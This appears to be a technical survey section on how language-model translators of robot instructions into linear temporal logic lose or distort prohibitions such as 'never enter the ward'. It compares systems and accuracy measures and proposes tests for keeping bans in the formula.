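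Test data can also contain such errors. Chen and colleagues print one office-email example in which a new incident "does not get observed", but the reference formula has no negation, so a translator that kept the "not" would be marked wrong.

### Translating the sentence in pieces

Other designs concentrate on the later steps, where a model has to turn many facts into one formula. nl2spec builds the formula in stages and pairs fragments of the sentence with pieces of formula, so that a person can check them:

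- "take the sample to the lab, then return to the dock": F(lab ∧ F dock)
- "never enter the ward": G ¬ward

This makes a wrong piece easy to see, such as G ward beside the fragment "never enter the ward". A missing piece is harder to notice because the remaining line is correct, and the user has to go back to the original sentence to find the omission. nl2spec also removes one source of error by relying on the user to supply the grounding, for example a list matching "grant 1" to its symbol. When English, Walker and colleagues tested nl2spec in VLTL-Bench, they left out its human check, so its scores there don't show how much the check helps.

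In Req2LTL, a system by Ma and colleagues, a language model instead breaks the requirement into a tree, with operators such as "globally", "and" and "until" at the branches and simple facts at the ends. A program checks the tree's structure, and fixed rules turn it into a formula. With GPT-4o, this raised the number of correct formulas from 49 to 99 out of 112. The system can also draw the tree for an engineer to inspect, and experts used these drawings to correct the other 13 formulas within ten minutes.

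If a sentence doesn't say when a requirement applies, Req2LTL puts "globally" (G) around it, which is particularly helpful for prohibitions. This default prevents the most common mistake people made in the study by Greenman and colleagues, which was leaving out the "always". It suits standing rules, and most spacecraft requirements are standing rules. It would be wrong for an errand like "go to the lab" (F lab), because G F lab means visiting the lab again and again forever.

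However, the operators that Ma and colleagues list for the tree don't include "not", so a ban has to put its negation inside one of the facts at the ends, for example as "globally, InWard = False". This is the "avoid" trap again. If the model writes True instead of False, the tree has the same shape, so a check of its structure wouldn't catch the error.

Ma and colleagues also give an example of how "unless" can go wrong. A navigation system that uses two inertial modules must take the weighted average of their angles, "unless the system switches to single module or GPS signal is restored". With the two exceptions combined into one, the formulas are:

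- GPT-4o, translating directly: G((dual ∧ ¬exception) → average)
- Reference: G(dual → (average U exception))

GPT-4o translated "unless" as a condition to check at each moment, while in the reference it marks the event that ends the rule. The reference entails GPT-4o's formula but not the other way round, so the direct translation is weaker. If the system leaves dual mode before either exception occurs, GPT-4o's formula stops requiring the average, while the reference requires it until an exception happens. The reference also uses strong until, so it requires an exception to happen eventually, which the sentence doesn't require.

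Whether GPT-4o's reading is a mistake depends on the sentence. If a robot is told "During an outbreak, stay out of the ward unless a nurse calls you in," most people would expect the ban to lapse when the outbreak ends, even if no nurse ever called. That is the condition reading, G((outbreak ∧ ¬call) → ¬ward). The until reading would keep the robot out of the ward until somebody called it.

### Why a well-formed formula can still lack the clause

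Several translators guarantee that their output is a valid formula. This is useful because a planner can't use a formula with a missing bracket, but a valid formula can still leave out the prohibition.

GraFT guarantees a grammatical formula by applying the grammar of temporal logic while the model writes. Before each new symbol, the program works out which symbols the grammar allows next, never more than about 20, and rules out the rest. If the model has written F(lab ∧ F dock), it can write ∧ and continue with the ban, or it can stop. The grammar allows both, so it doesn't prevent the model from leaving out the ban.

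More generally, whether the guarantee holds depends only on the output. A translator that turned every instruction into the formula "true", which allows every trace, would satisfy it. The guarantee can't ensure that the output keeps a prohibition, because that also depends on the instruction.

GraFT's results show that a translator can produce only grammatical formulas and still get most of them wrong. After training on 2,000 examples from a navigation dataset, GraFT got 99.1% of that dataset's formulas right, but after training on two other datasets instead, it got 21.2% right. Every formula was grammatical in both cases.

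Another way to get valid formulas is to have the model write a program. Language models have seen far more Python than temporal logic, so Rabiei, Kumar A.R. and colleagues (2025), in *LTLCodeGen*, give the model a small library of Python functions, one for each operator, and run the code it writes. If the code crashes, the model gets the error message and tries again. For the errand, the code might look like this (some of the function names are made up):

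```python
lab, dock, ward = ap("lab"), ap("dock"), ap("ward")
errand = ltl_eventually(ltl_and(lab, ltl_eventually(dock)))
stay_out = ltl_always(ltl_not(ward))
return errand
```

The last line should be `return ltl_and(errand, stay_out)`. Python allows unused variables, so the program runs and returns a valid formula without the ban. Someone skimming the code would still see a correct line about the ward.

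Rabiei and colleagues compared this method with an earlier one in which the model writes the formula directly, with up to three retries. They gave both methods the same robot tasks. The "avoidance" group below also included some tasks with conditions, and the "ordering" group had instructions such as "Visit the desk, then the couch, and do not go by the chair". With the smaller of their two models, GPT-4o-mini, the results were:

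| | Correct | Invalid formula | Valid formula, wrong plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidance, 10 tasks: formula written directly | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| Avoidance, 10 tasks: code | 7 | 0 | 3 |
| Ordering, 15 tasks: formula written directly | 2 | 9 | 4 |
| Ordering, 15 tasks: code | 4 | 0 | 11 |

Writing code eliminated the invalid formulas, but most of them seem to have become valid formulas with the wrong meaning. This can be less safe, because an invalid formula at least stops the robot. The numbers are small, and they don't show how many of the wrong plans broke a prohibition. The larger model, GPT-4o, got all 25 tasks right with the code method, so the problem may shrink as models improve.

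LTLCodeGen also limits prohibitions, because Rabiei and colleagues assume that every instruction is a co-safety formula, which rules out G ¬ward. The formula ¬ward U (lab ∧ (¬ward U dock)) fits the assumption and keeps the robot out of the ward until it has been to the lab and returned to the dock. That is enough for this errand, but the ban then ends, so if "never" was meant to apply to tomorrow's errands too, somebody has to add it again.

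### Asking whether anything is forbidden

In all these designs, the model has to include the ban on its own initiative. Schön and colleagues take a different approach and ask about it every time. Their translator doesn't write a formula at all. A small classifier, a model that chooses among given answers, goes through a fixed list of questions about the instruction, and a program turns the answers into a formula. For the errand, the important ones are:

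| Question | Answer | Part of the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Must the robot visit certain places? | yes | F(… ∧ F …) |
| Which, and in what order? | lab, dock | F(lab ∧ F dock) |
| Must the robot never go to a certain place? | yes | G ¬… |
| Which? | ward | G ¬ward |

The program joins the parts with "and". It always adds G and ¬ together, so if the answers are right, it can't produce F ¬ward or leave out the "always". The problem with "avoid" also mostly disappears, since "avoid the ward" and "never enter the ward" should both get a "yes" to the same question.

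An omission is now a wrong "no" to the third question. This is easier to deal with than a clause missing from text, because a developer can count how often the classifier gets that question wrong and add training examples for it. The classifier also gives a probability for each answer, so a system could stop and ask the user when "no" is only slightly more probable than "yes". Schön and colleagues wanted a translator that works without asking for clarification, so theirs takes the more probable answer.

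However, nothing flags a wrong "no" when it happens, because the program still ignores follow-up answers about anything the classifier has judged absent. If the classifier answered "no" to the third question and "ward" to the fourth, the formula would be F(lab ∧ F dock). If the classifier answers "no" to every question, the program returns "true", which is a well-formed formula but forbids nothing.

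The list of questions also limits which prohibitions the translator can express. In one test, a robot moves between numbered places and handles objects, and the list has room for three bans of the same kind. It can't fit an instruction that forbids four separate places, or a ban on a combination, such as G ¬(house_4 ∧ p_bottle_2), "never pick up bottle 2 at house 4". The translator has to leave such a ban out or replace it with a different one. This was rare in the test, where the list could express 674 of the 678 reference formulas. But Schön and colleagues wrote the list after looking at those formulas, so a new user's prohibitions might fit less well.

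The list of possible answers can also be incomplete. For this robot, a hand-written rule extracts place names from the instruction, and the classifier chooses from them. In 1.8% of cases, the list lacked a name the formula needed because of typos and inconsistent names in the data. If the user misspells "ward", the classifier may correctly detect that a place is forbidden but be unable to select it.

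For instructions that no fixed list can cover, Schön and colleagues built a second version, which asks only "which symbol goes here?" and works from the outside of the formula inwards. For the errand, the correct answers are:

```
Round 1   ∧
Round 2   F          G
Round 3   ∧          ¬
Round 4   lab, F     ward
Round 5   dock
```

This version can express any formula up to a set depth, including the ban on the bottle. But it no longer includes a question about whether anything is forbidden, which was the main advantage of the first version. If the classifier chooses F instead of ∧ in round 1, the whole formula goes inside an "eventually", and even a perfectly translated ban (G ¬ward) would apply only from some later moment on.

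## How often translation loses or distorts a prohibition

No study appears to have published a retention rate, meaning how often the formula for an instruction with a prohibition still imposes that prohibition in full. Researchers usually report how often the whole formula is right, which doesn't show how many of the errors are lost prohibitions.

*Grounding Complex Natural Language Commands for Temporal Tasks in Unseen Environments* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to directly counting lost prohibitions. In a demonstration, the researchers gave 58 commands to a four-legged robot that used their translator, Lang2LTL, and listed every outcome. Of these, 27 contain a prohibition worded with "never", "avoid", "do not" or "not permitted", and Lang2LTL translated all 27 correctly. Eight of the 27 were impossible, such as going to the counter but never visiting the counter, and the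 planner correctly did not start. Lang2LTL translated six of the eight "at most" commands correctly.

Another method, in which a language model writes Python code for the robot without using a formula, handled 15 of the same 27 commands. In seven cases the code wouldn't run, and in five the model misunderstood the task, though the list of outcomes doesn't show whether it misunderstood the prohibition.

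A score of 27 out of 27 is encouraging, but the commands closely resemble the training data. Liu and colleagues trained Lang2LTL on 120,000 sentences made by joining pairs of simpler ones, and many of the commands have that form ("visit the couch, in addition never go to the door"). In a separate test, they withheld whole types of formula from training, and only general-purpose models working from a prompt got a meaningful share of the withheld types right. A fine-tuned translator that has never seen a "not after" rule may therefore fail on most such rules, even if it handles "never" well.

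### What each accuracy measure can detect

Suppose the reference formula for the errand is F(lab ∧ F dock) ∧ G ¬ward. Here is how the usual measures judge seven possible outputs:

| Output | Exact match | Equivalent | Reference entails output | Output entails reference | Output entails G ¬ward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ¬F ward ∧ F(lab ∧ F dock) | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| F(lab ∧ F dock) | no | no | yes | no | **no** |
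| F lab ∧ G ¬ward | no | no | yes | no | yes |
| F(lab ∧ F dock) ∧ G ¬ward ∧ G ¬hall | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| F(lab ∧ F dock) ∧ F ward | no | no | no | no | **no** |
| F(hall ∧ F dock) ∧ G ¬ward | no | no | no | no | yes |
| F lab ∧ G ¬lab | no | no | no | yes | yes, but no trace satisfies it |

Exact match compares the text of the two formulas, so it rejects the first output even though it is correct. Correct formulas for the same requirement do vary in practice. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026), six models translated each requirement five times. GPT 5.2 was the most accurate of the six on a single attempt and also the least likely to write the same formula twice, partly because it found different ways to express the same meaning.

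An equivalence check accepts only the first of the seven outputs. It always rejects a formula that has lost the prohibition, but here it also rejects three satisfiable formulas that kept it.

One-way entailment gives more information about the error. If the reference entails the output but not the reverse, the output is strictly weaker, meaning that it allows everything it should and also something it shouldn't. A translator that drops a clause produces this result. But the second and third outputs get identical marks in the first four columns, even though one dropped the prohibition and the other dropped the return to the dock. Only the last column distinguishes them, and none of the studies discussed here reports that measure.

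Trace tests run the output on example traces and compare its verdicts with the correct ones. They catch a missing prohibition only if one of the traces violates only that prohibition, such as "dock, ward, lab, ward, dock". To catch a prohibition that stops applying at the lab, the test also needs a trace that enters the ward only on the way home. VLTL-Bench has one violating trace per sentence, so it can't include both traces.

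### What the current accuracy figures allow

Schön and colleagues ran two large cloud models once each on three benchmarks and scored them by equivalence:

| | Open APs (678 instructions) | Unseen Patterns (1,992) | Mine Rover (599) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.0% | 74.0% | 97.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, low reasoning effort | 88.5% | 73.3% | 96.2% |
| Their own small translator | 80.0% | 66.3% | 95.4% |

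Open APs, the test described earlier with numbered places and objects, comes from *ConformalNL2LTL* (Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Unseen Patterns has sentences about colours, with deeply nested temporal operators, and Mine Rover has commands for a vehicle that inspects a mine.

The two cloud models score within three points of each other on every benchmark, but each model's score varies by about 23 points between benchmarks. Accuracy therefore depends as much on the test sentences as on the model. Quansah and Bonnah (*NeuroNL2LTL*, 2026) used long requirements from thirteen fields, including aerospace and medical devices. Their own translator got 27.8% right, and the best of the older general-purpose models they tried got 15.4%.

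These figures do put a ceiling on lost prohibitions. If the reference formulas are right, a formula that has lost its prohibition is never equivalent to the reference, so every loss is among the errors. If a translator gets a share E of all formulas wrong, and a share p of the instructions contain a prohibition, then

share of prohibitions lost ≤ E / p

On Open APs, Claude Opus 5.5 got 9% of instructions wrong. If every instruction contained a prohibition, it could have lost at most 9% of the prohibitions. If one instruction in four did, it could have lost up to 36%, and if one in ten did, up to 90%.

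Sundarsingh and colleagues designed their translator to reach a success rate that the user chooses, such as 95%. When the first model is unsure, the translator asks a second model and then the user. The guarantee is an average over all instructions, so if a tenth of them contain a prohibition, a translator could meet the 95% target and still get half of the prohibitions wrong.

Finding the actual rate, rather than a ceiling, requires sorting the errors by pattern. Schön and colleagues include "avoid" (G ¬a) and "avoid until" among their patterns, but their appendices give each translator's overall accuracy and don't break down the errors by pattern. Claude Opus 5.5 got about 17 of the 599 rover commands wrong, few enough to sort quickly by hand. Schön and colleagues have promised to publish their code and the rover benchmark once a venue accepts the paper. Sundarsingh and colleagues have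 already released their test data, so anyone could rerun Open APs and check its errors.

### Weaker formulas and stronger ones

Danso, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Syntax Is Easy, Semantics Is Hard*, did test entailment in each direction. They gave seven models, from GPT-3.5-Turbo to Gemini 2.5 Flash, 447 sentences from logic textbooks and from the study by Greenman and colleagues. Averaged over all models and prompts, the results were:

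| | Share of outputs |
|---|---|
| Equivalent to the reference | 24.37% |
| Entailed by the reference | 34.45% |
| Entail the reference | 31.51% |

Equivalent formulas are counted in all three rows. Subtracting them leaves about 10% of outputs (34.45 − 24.37) that were strictly weaker than the reference and about 7% (31.51 − 24.37) that were strictly stronger. A formula that entails the reference also entails every prohibition in it, so prohibitions could be lost only in the weaker 10% or in outputs where neither formula entails the other.

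Danso and colleagues instead interpret the gap between 34.45% and 31.51% as a sign of "over-specification", meaning formulas that demand too much. By their own definitions, the gap suggests formulas that demand too little, since a formula that the reference entails demands less than the reference. The labels may be mixed up. They call the 34.45% "soundness" and define it three times as the reference entailing the output, but a note to their summary table labels that direction "completeness". If the note is right, the 10% and the 7% should be swapped.

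I would not lean on the exact sizes either.

In one row of a later experiment, 44.19% of outputs entail the reference and 47.22% are equivalent to it. Any output equivalent to the reference also entails it, so the first figure can't be lower if both percentages cover the same outputs. Some of the subtractions may therefore compare slightly different sets of outputs.

The averages also cover old models and some poor prompts. Only about half of the outputs were valid formulas, while the best combination of model and prompt reached 72% equivalence. For the later experiment, Danso and colleagues switched to Claude 4.5, which is newer but no longer current. On 56 of the sentences from Greenman's study, with the propositions supplied, 46% to 54% of its formulas were equivalent to the reference, depending on the prompt. Another 17% to 26% were strictly weaker, and 7% to 13% were strictly stronger.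 On 56 security requirements, stronger formulas outnumbered weaker ones.

A formula can be weaker than the reference without having lost a prohibition. It may have dropped a goal, as F lab ∧ G ¬ward does, or the original sentence may never have contained a prohibition. The formula may also use weak until where the reference uses strong until, which counts as an error but keeps the whole prohibition. Quansah and Bonnah classified 100 wrong formulas by hand and attributed 28% to confusion between "until" and related operators, often weak until in place of strong until.

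A faulty reference can also cause a correct translation to be counted as an error. Danso and colleagues discuss the prohibition "No more than one thread can have the lock." They give the usual translation as ¬(x1 ∧ x2), where x1 and x2 mean that the first and second thread have the lock. As printed, this formula has no G, so it covers only the first state. A translator that wrote the correct G ¬(x1 ∧ x2) would be marked wrong against that reference for being too strict.

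### Which errors lose a prohibition

Lists of translation errors rarely have a category for prohibitions, but some of their categories show how a prohibition could be lost. Of the wrong formulas from Quansah and Bonnah's translator, 7.4% were true of every trace, so any prohibition in those requirements was lost. Another 12.3% were contradictions. Most of the rest looked like ordinary formulas, and in the 100 that Quansah and Bonnah sorted, the most common fault (41%) was an operator that applied to the wrong part of the formula.

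That fault can easily weaken a prohibition. *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) describes a small test with signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL that can attach time limits to its operators. ChatGPT had to list every reading of five deliberately ambiguous sentences. It found all the expected readings for three, and its main error on the others was to start a prohibition at the wrong time. In one case, the robot had to avoid place A for 15 time units during the second step of its task, which was to reach place C. ChatGPT's formula started the 15 units when the robot arrived at C, so the robot could cross A on the way there.

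The same mistake can happen on the hospital map with "Take the sample to the lab, then return to the dock without entering the ward". The formula F(lab ∧ F(dock ∧ G ¬ward)) applies the prohibition only once the robot is back at the dock, so the robot could still enter the ward on the return trip.

Another error confuses a state with an event, which is the difference discussed earlier between "never be in" and "never enter". *ReasonSTL* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 75 wrong formulas from GPT-5.4. In 40% of them, the model had wrongly added an event such as *rise* or *fall* because the sentence contained "rises above" or "drops below". If a fridge must never rise above 8 degrees, a formula about the event forbids crossing 8 degrees but allows a fridge that starts at 12 to stay there.

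#### Prohibitions worded as permissions

Newcomb and Ochoa provide the clearest evidence about particular prohibitions. They took 15 requirements from real specification documents, collected 450 formulas from their six models, and judged each formula by hand. About three quarters were correct. The models did far worse on two requirements than on the rest, and both of these attach a prohibition to a permission.

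One concerns a group call in which only the person who started it may talk and everyone else may just listen. Only 27% of the formulas were correct, and three of the six models failed on all five attempts. Many formulas covered the caller and left out the listeners, or the other way round. For any one user, the two halves could be written as

- G(caller → can_talk): if you started the call, you can talk.
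- G(¬caller → ¬can_talk): if you didn't, you can't.

The second line is the prohibition. Without it, everyone on the call may talk. Newcomb and Ochoa don't report how often each line was missing, so the 73% error rate for formulas doesn't show how often the prohibition was lost.

The other requirement permits an operator to override an automatic setting manually, except during two special conditions called EMCON and HERO. Only 17% of the formulas were correct. With the propositions renamed, a typical wrong one from GPT-5 mini was

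G((auto ∧ ¬emcon ∧ ¬hero) → X override_allowed)

This formula requires the system to allow an override when neither condition holds. When either condition holds, the part before the arrow is false, so the formula is satisfied whether or not the system allows an override. The missing prohibition is G((emcon ∨ hero) → ¬override_allowed). Checking that the original formula mentions both exceptions would not reveal this omission, because it names them both.

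The instruction "You may enter the ward except while visitors are there" is easy to mistranslate in the same way. The permission needs no formula, because a robot may do whatever the formula doesn't forbid. Only the exception needs translating, as G(visitors → ¬ward).

Four of the six models got the override rule wrong in all five attempts, so taking each model's most common answer would not have corrected the error. On the other 13 requirements, about 83% of single attempts were correct.

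The most common fault in the wrong formulas was missing logic, such as an omitted phrase, with 32 cases. In 23 cases, the formula could be true even when the system violated the requirement. In 12, the formula defined a proposition but never used it, like the unused line of Python that mentions the ward. Some formulas had several faults, so these counts overlap.

### Measuring the retention rate directly

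The missing measurement isn't difficult to make. The tester needs instructions that each contain a prohibition, a hand-written formula P for each prohibition, and a solver that checks whether a formula is satisfiable, meaning that at least one trace satisfies it. The tester should give the translator the proposition names, since the solver can't compare a formula about *ward* with one about *hospital_room_2*.

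The tester translates each instruction twice, once as it stands and once with the prohibition deleted. For the errand, P is G ¬ward and the second version is "Take the sample to the lab, then return to the dock". Call the two outputs A and B. There are three checks:

1. A is satisfiable. A contradiction entails every formula, so without this check "F lab ∧ G ¬lab" would count as keeping the prohibition.
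2. A entails P. The solver tests this by looking for a trace that satisfies A ∧ ¬P. If A is F(lab ∧ F dock), it finds one, such as "dock, ward, lab, ward, dock", and that trace shows exactly what the loss permits.
3. B does not entail P.

The third check tests whether the prohibition in A came from the instruction. If every example in the translator's prompt contains G ¬ward, the model may copy it from the examples, and A would pass the first two checks even if the user's clause had no effect on the translation.

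| A entails P | B entails P | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | The translator kept the prohibition |
| no | no | The translator lost it |
| yes | yes | The prohibition came from somewhere else, so this pair shows nothing |
| no | yes | Adding the prohibition to the instruction removed it from the formula |

Comparing A with B also helps classify the losses. If A and B are equivalent, the clause had no effect, and the loss is an omission. If A is satisfiable and entails ¬P (here, F ward), the loss is a reversal. Most other losses are weakenings. If A entails P but no longer entails B, the translation keeps the prohibition but no longer requires the whole errand.

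The solver's constraints should include the fact that the robot can't be in two rooms at once, or the solver will accept "F lab ∧ G ward" as satisfiable. They should omit the routes, because in a building where the robot couldn't reach the ward, every formula would seem to keep the prohibition. For ambiguous wording, P should be the weakest reasonable reading, such as weak until for "stay out until it is cleaned". Otherwise the test would fail translations that don't guarantee the room will be cleaned.

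#### How many instructions to test

If the true loss rate is r, the chance of seeing no losses in n independent trials is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence. For 300 trials,

(1 − r)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so r ≈ 0.01

A translator with no losses in 300 trials therefore loses at most about 1% of prohibitions. A good approximation for other sample sizes is 3/n:

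| Trials without a loss | Upper bound on the loss rate |
|---|---|
| 27 | 10.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The first row matches the size of the Lang2LTL demonstration, so a perfect score there is still compatible with losing one prohibition in ten. A single loss raises the number of trials needed for the 1% bound from 299 to 473, and two losses raise it to 628. Whether 1% is low enough depends on the job. At that rate, a robot that receives 50 prohibitions a day could lose one every two days.

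The trials also have to be independent and resemble what users will ask. Translating ten sentences 30 times each gives 300 outputs but little evidence about an eleventh, which could fail far more often. The override rule failed 25 times out of 30, while other requirements never failed. Similarly, 300 correct translations of "never enter the ward" give no bound for prohibitions that use "except" or "not after". A tester who wants the 1% bound for each of the eight kinds of prohibition in the earlier table needs about 2,400 different instructions.

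## Checking a formula for a missing prohibition before it is used

The direct test of retention uses handwritten formulas to rate a translator in advance. When a user gives the robot a new instruction, nobody has written the right formula yet, so the builder has to check the translator's output another way. Catching a lost prohibition at this point matters because a monitor that later enforces the same formula would also let the robot through the ward.

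Suppose the translator has dropped "never enter the ward" and returned F(lab ∧ F dock). The checks below are ordered from those a program can run alone to those that take a person's time.

### Parsing and satisfiability

Deleting a clause leaves the formula well formed and never removes an allowed trace, so neither parsing the formula nor testing it on allowed traces will reveal a missing prohibition. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) describes a translator that passes its output directly to a verification tool's parser, which rejects formulas with syntax errors such as a missing bracket.

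The next check is for satisfiability. Quansah and Bonnah use Spot, a software library for LTL, to turn the formula into an automaton (a machine that reads a trace state by state) and check whether the automaton accepts any trace. This catches contradictions such as F lab ∧ G ¬lab.

The builder can also test whether the formula's negation is satisfiable, which shows whether the formula forbids anything. This catches a translator that returned "true". But F(lab ∧ F dock) forbids staying at the dock forever, so it passes this check too.

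### Sampling several formulas and voting

A language model may give different formulas when a program asks it twice, so the builder can ask several times and compare. Wu, Xiong and colleagues, in *SELP*, did this for drones and robot arms, with commands such as "Don't visit the black room before the orange room". A language model explains and paraphrases the command 20 times, and a fine-tuned model translates each paraphrase into ten formulas. Spot then sorts the 200 formulas into groups of equivalent ones, and the program uses a formula from the largest group. Voting raised accuracy on all four test sets:

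| | Without voting | With voting |
|---|---|---|
| Drone navigation | 88.4% | 98.0% |
| Moving blocks on a table | 87.4% | 95.2% |
| OSM, an older dataset | 92.7% | 96.6% |
| CleanUp, an older dataset | 91.0% | 96.0% |

Wu and colleagues argue that voting gives high confidence when the model is right more than half the time. When it is wrong more than half the time, voting makes things worse. Suppose the translator omits the ban with probability q each time it translates this instruction, and the builder takes five independent samples. The majority omits the ban if at least three samples do:

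P = 10q³(1 − q)² + 5q⁴(1 − q) + q⁵

| Omission rate q | Majority of five omits the ban | All five omit it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9% | 0.001% |
| 30% | 16% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 50% | 3% |
| 60% | 68% | 8% |
| 90% | 99% | 59% |

A 30% omission rate falls to about 16%, but a 60% rate rises to about 68%. More samples strengthen both effects. With 201, the 30% rate falls to practically zero and the 60% rate rises above 99%.

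The rate q applies to a single instruction and can't be inferred from a translator's average accuracy. If a translator always gets 70% of instructions right and repeats the same wrong translation for each of the other 30%, all five samples agree on every instruction, and voting leaves the error rate at 30%. Real translators also repeat some of their errors. In *SCP-NL2TL*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled five signal temporal logic formulas per sentence from GPT-5.2. Even when the samples agreed, the translation was wrong 37.5% of the time.

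Paraphrasing the command first, as Wu and colleagues do, may help because it gives the translator several wordings. But if a paraphrase drops the "never", all ten formulas made from that paraphrase will probably lack the ban.

Omissions also have an advantage in this kind of vote, because they tend to produce the same formula. Suppose that out of ten formulas

- four omit the ban and are otherwise right,
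- three are correct, and
- three keep the ban but get the order of the lab and the dock wrong.

Six of the ten formulas keep the ban, but they are split among smaller groups, so the four that omit it form the largest group and win. Counting how many formulas entail G ¬ward would give the right answer, but only a builder who already knows about the ward would think to do that.

The samples are more useful for flagging a possible omission than for a majority vote. If the system stops whenever they disagree, an omission gets through only when all five samples omit the ban. At a 60% omission rate, that happens 8% of the time, compared with 68% under a majority vote. However, this causes more interruptions, since at a 30% omission rate the samples would disagree about the ban 83% of the time.

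### Translating the formula back into words

When every sample omits the ban, the formulas can agree with one another even though none of them matches the user's sentence. A language model can translate a formula back into English so that it can be compared with that sentence. F(lab ∧ F dock) becomes something like "At some point the robot is in the lab, and then or later it is at the dock". The translation doesn't mention the ward, and someone who can't read LTL could notice that.

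Wang and colleagues automate the comparison. One model, instructed not to add or drop conditions, writes the English version. A second model compares it with the original and gives four marks, each out of 100, for logical structure, temporal operators, time constraints and overall meaning. The system averages the marks and converts the result into a suspicion score from 0 (perfect agreement) to 1. It then averages this score with a second one that measures how much the five sampled formulas disagree. If the final score is above a threshold, the system withholds the formula.

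One of the accepted examples, "if at some time (prop_1), never (prop_2)", contains a prohibition. Its formula was F prop_1 → G ¬prop_2, and the back-translation into English ended "it is always the case that prop_2 does not happen". The example's suspicion score on the back-translation was 0.043.

A missing ban should score worse, but averaging reduces its effect. Plain LTL has no time limits, and the second model is told to give 100 for time constraints when neither sentence has any. Suppose it notices the missing ward and gives 60, 70, 100 and 60. The average is 72.5, so the suspicion score is 0.275. If all five samples omitted the ban, the disagreement score is 0, and the combined score drops to about 0.14. The threshold determines whether that is high enough to stop the formula.

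In the tests, the combined score was helpful but far from reliable. For LTL, Wang and colleagues used sentences from the benchmark by Chen and colleagues, and GPT-5.2 got between 50% and 65% of the formulas wrong, depending on sentence length. When a wrong formula was compared with a right one, the wrong one had the more suspicious combined score 71% of the time, where chance would give 50%. For the shortest sentences, with at most two propositions, the figure was only 58%. Nearly all the errors in this group were wrong operators or operators applied to the wrong part, and the resulting formulas still sounded plausible in English. "Never enter the ward" on its own would fall in this group, but Wang and colleagues don't report separate results for prohibitions.

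The comparison has to be with the user's sentence. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, tested a different loop on 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law. They turned each rule into a formula, the formula into English, and the English into a second formula, and then had a solver check whether the two formulas were equivalent. They point out that this can miss a dropped clause. The errand shows why:

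```
Sentence          Take the sample to the lab, then return to the dock,
                  and never enter the ward.
First formula     F(lab ∧ F dock)
Back in English   Go to the lab, then to the dock.
Second formula    F(lab ∧ F dock)
```

The two formulas match. To measure how often matching formulas still departed from the law, Amrollahi and colleagues used a separate language model to compare the English version with the original rule. It labelled the English version as unrelated or contradictory to the original for about 16% of the rules that passed the matching check and about 29% of those that failed. These figures are rough because that model also makes mistakes.

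The check can also reject a correct first formula when the rule contains an exception, such as an "unless" clause. For some rules that suspend a duty under a condition, the English version restated the exception as a positive rule, so the second formula had the opposite meaning.

Counting shared words is a poor way to compare meanings, because "never enter the ward" and "enter the ward" differ by only one word. *VeriTrans* (2026), which covers translation into a simpler logic without time, scores how similar the two texts' words are, but warns that this doesn't test whether the sentence and the formula are equivalent.

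### Asking the user, and what an average guarantee allows

An automatic check can pass the doubtful cases to a person. Sundarsingh and colleagues do this while the translator is still writing. Their system builds the formula one symbol at a time:

1. It asks GPT-4o ten times for the next symbol and keeps every answer that is frequent enough. The cut-off comes from 200 instructions with known formulas.
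2. If one answer is left, the system uses it.
3. If several are left, it puts the same question to DeepSeek v3 and keeps only the answers that both models gave.
4. If there is still more than one, the user chooses.

For the errand, the ban can be lost at the symbol after F(lab ∧ F dock). That symbol could be ∧, which leads to the ban, or "/", which ends the formula. If both models split their outputs between the two, the user is asked to choose and has a good chance of remembering the ward. If GPT-4o outputs "/" all ten times, the formula ends without the ban and the user is not asked.

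Sundarsingh and colleagues tested the system on instructions such as "Never pick up crate 8" and "Pick up bottle 3 from kitchen 2 but never enter living room 1". They also tried it on unfamiliar kinds of task, such as sending messages and answering questions, without recalculating the cut-off.

| Target | Familiar tasks: correct | User helped | Unfamiliar tasks: correct | User helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
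| 95% | 94.4% | 0% | 79.5% | 3.5% |
| 97% | 96.8% | 2.5% | 80.5% | 4% |
| 99% | 99.2% | 4% | 84.5% | 6% |

("User helped" is the share of instructions where the user had to choose at least once.)

On familiar tasks, the system met its targets with very little help from the user. Without the second model, the user had to help with 30% to 36.5% of instructions. On unfamiliar tasks, 15% to 20% of the formulas were wrong, but the system requested help only slightly more often, so it didn't detect most of its mistakes. To address this, Wang and colleagues add a filter that withholds instructions that look too different from the ones used to set the threshold. When they applied a threshold to sentences of a different length, the filter lowered the rate of accepted errors in five of six tests.

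Even on familiar tasks, the target is an average over all instructions, so a translator can meet a 95% target and still get half the prohibitions wrong. If 100 of 1,000 instructions contain a prohibition, all 50 of the allowed errors could be among those 100. A 99% target still allows ten errors, or 10% of the prohibitions, and a 99.9% target allows one, or 1%. Real errors are unlikely to be this concentrated, but the guarantee doesn't rule it out.

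The guarantee that Wang and colleagues give is also an average. It limits the formulas that are both wrong and accepted as a share of *all* instructions, so the error rate among accepted formulas can be higher. With a 10% limit on signal temporal logic, the system accepted 34.7% of the formulas. If wrong formulas reached the full 10%, they made up about 29% of those accepted. On LTL, no threshold could meet the 10% limit for all sentence lengths together, so the system withheld every formula, which at least let no wrong ones through.

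A builder can get a guarantee for prohibitions by setting the threshold on prohibitions alone. Wang and colleagues already set separate thresholds for sentences of different lengths. Their rule is

(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α

where n is the number of test translations, k is how many of them the system wrongly accepted, and α is the limit. For a 1% limit, the builder needs at least 99 instructions with prohibitions and no wrongly accepted formulas. The system also has to recognise which new instructions contain a prohibition, and it should do so from the user's sentence, because the formula may have lost it.

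### Showing the user traces

Once the system has decided to ask, it needs a question that the user can answer. Showing the formula isn't ideal, since students in a study by Greenman and colleagues misread nearly a quarter of the formulas they saw. A trace such as "dock, ward, lab, ward, dock" is easier to judge, and most people who gave the errand could say at once whether it is acceptable.

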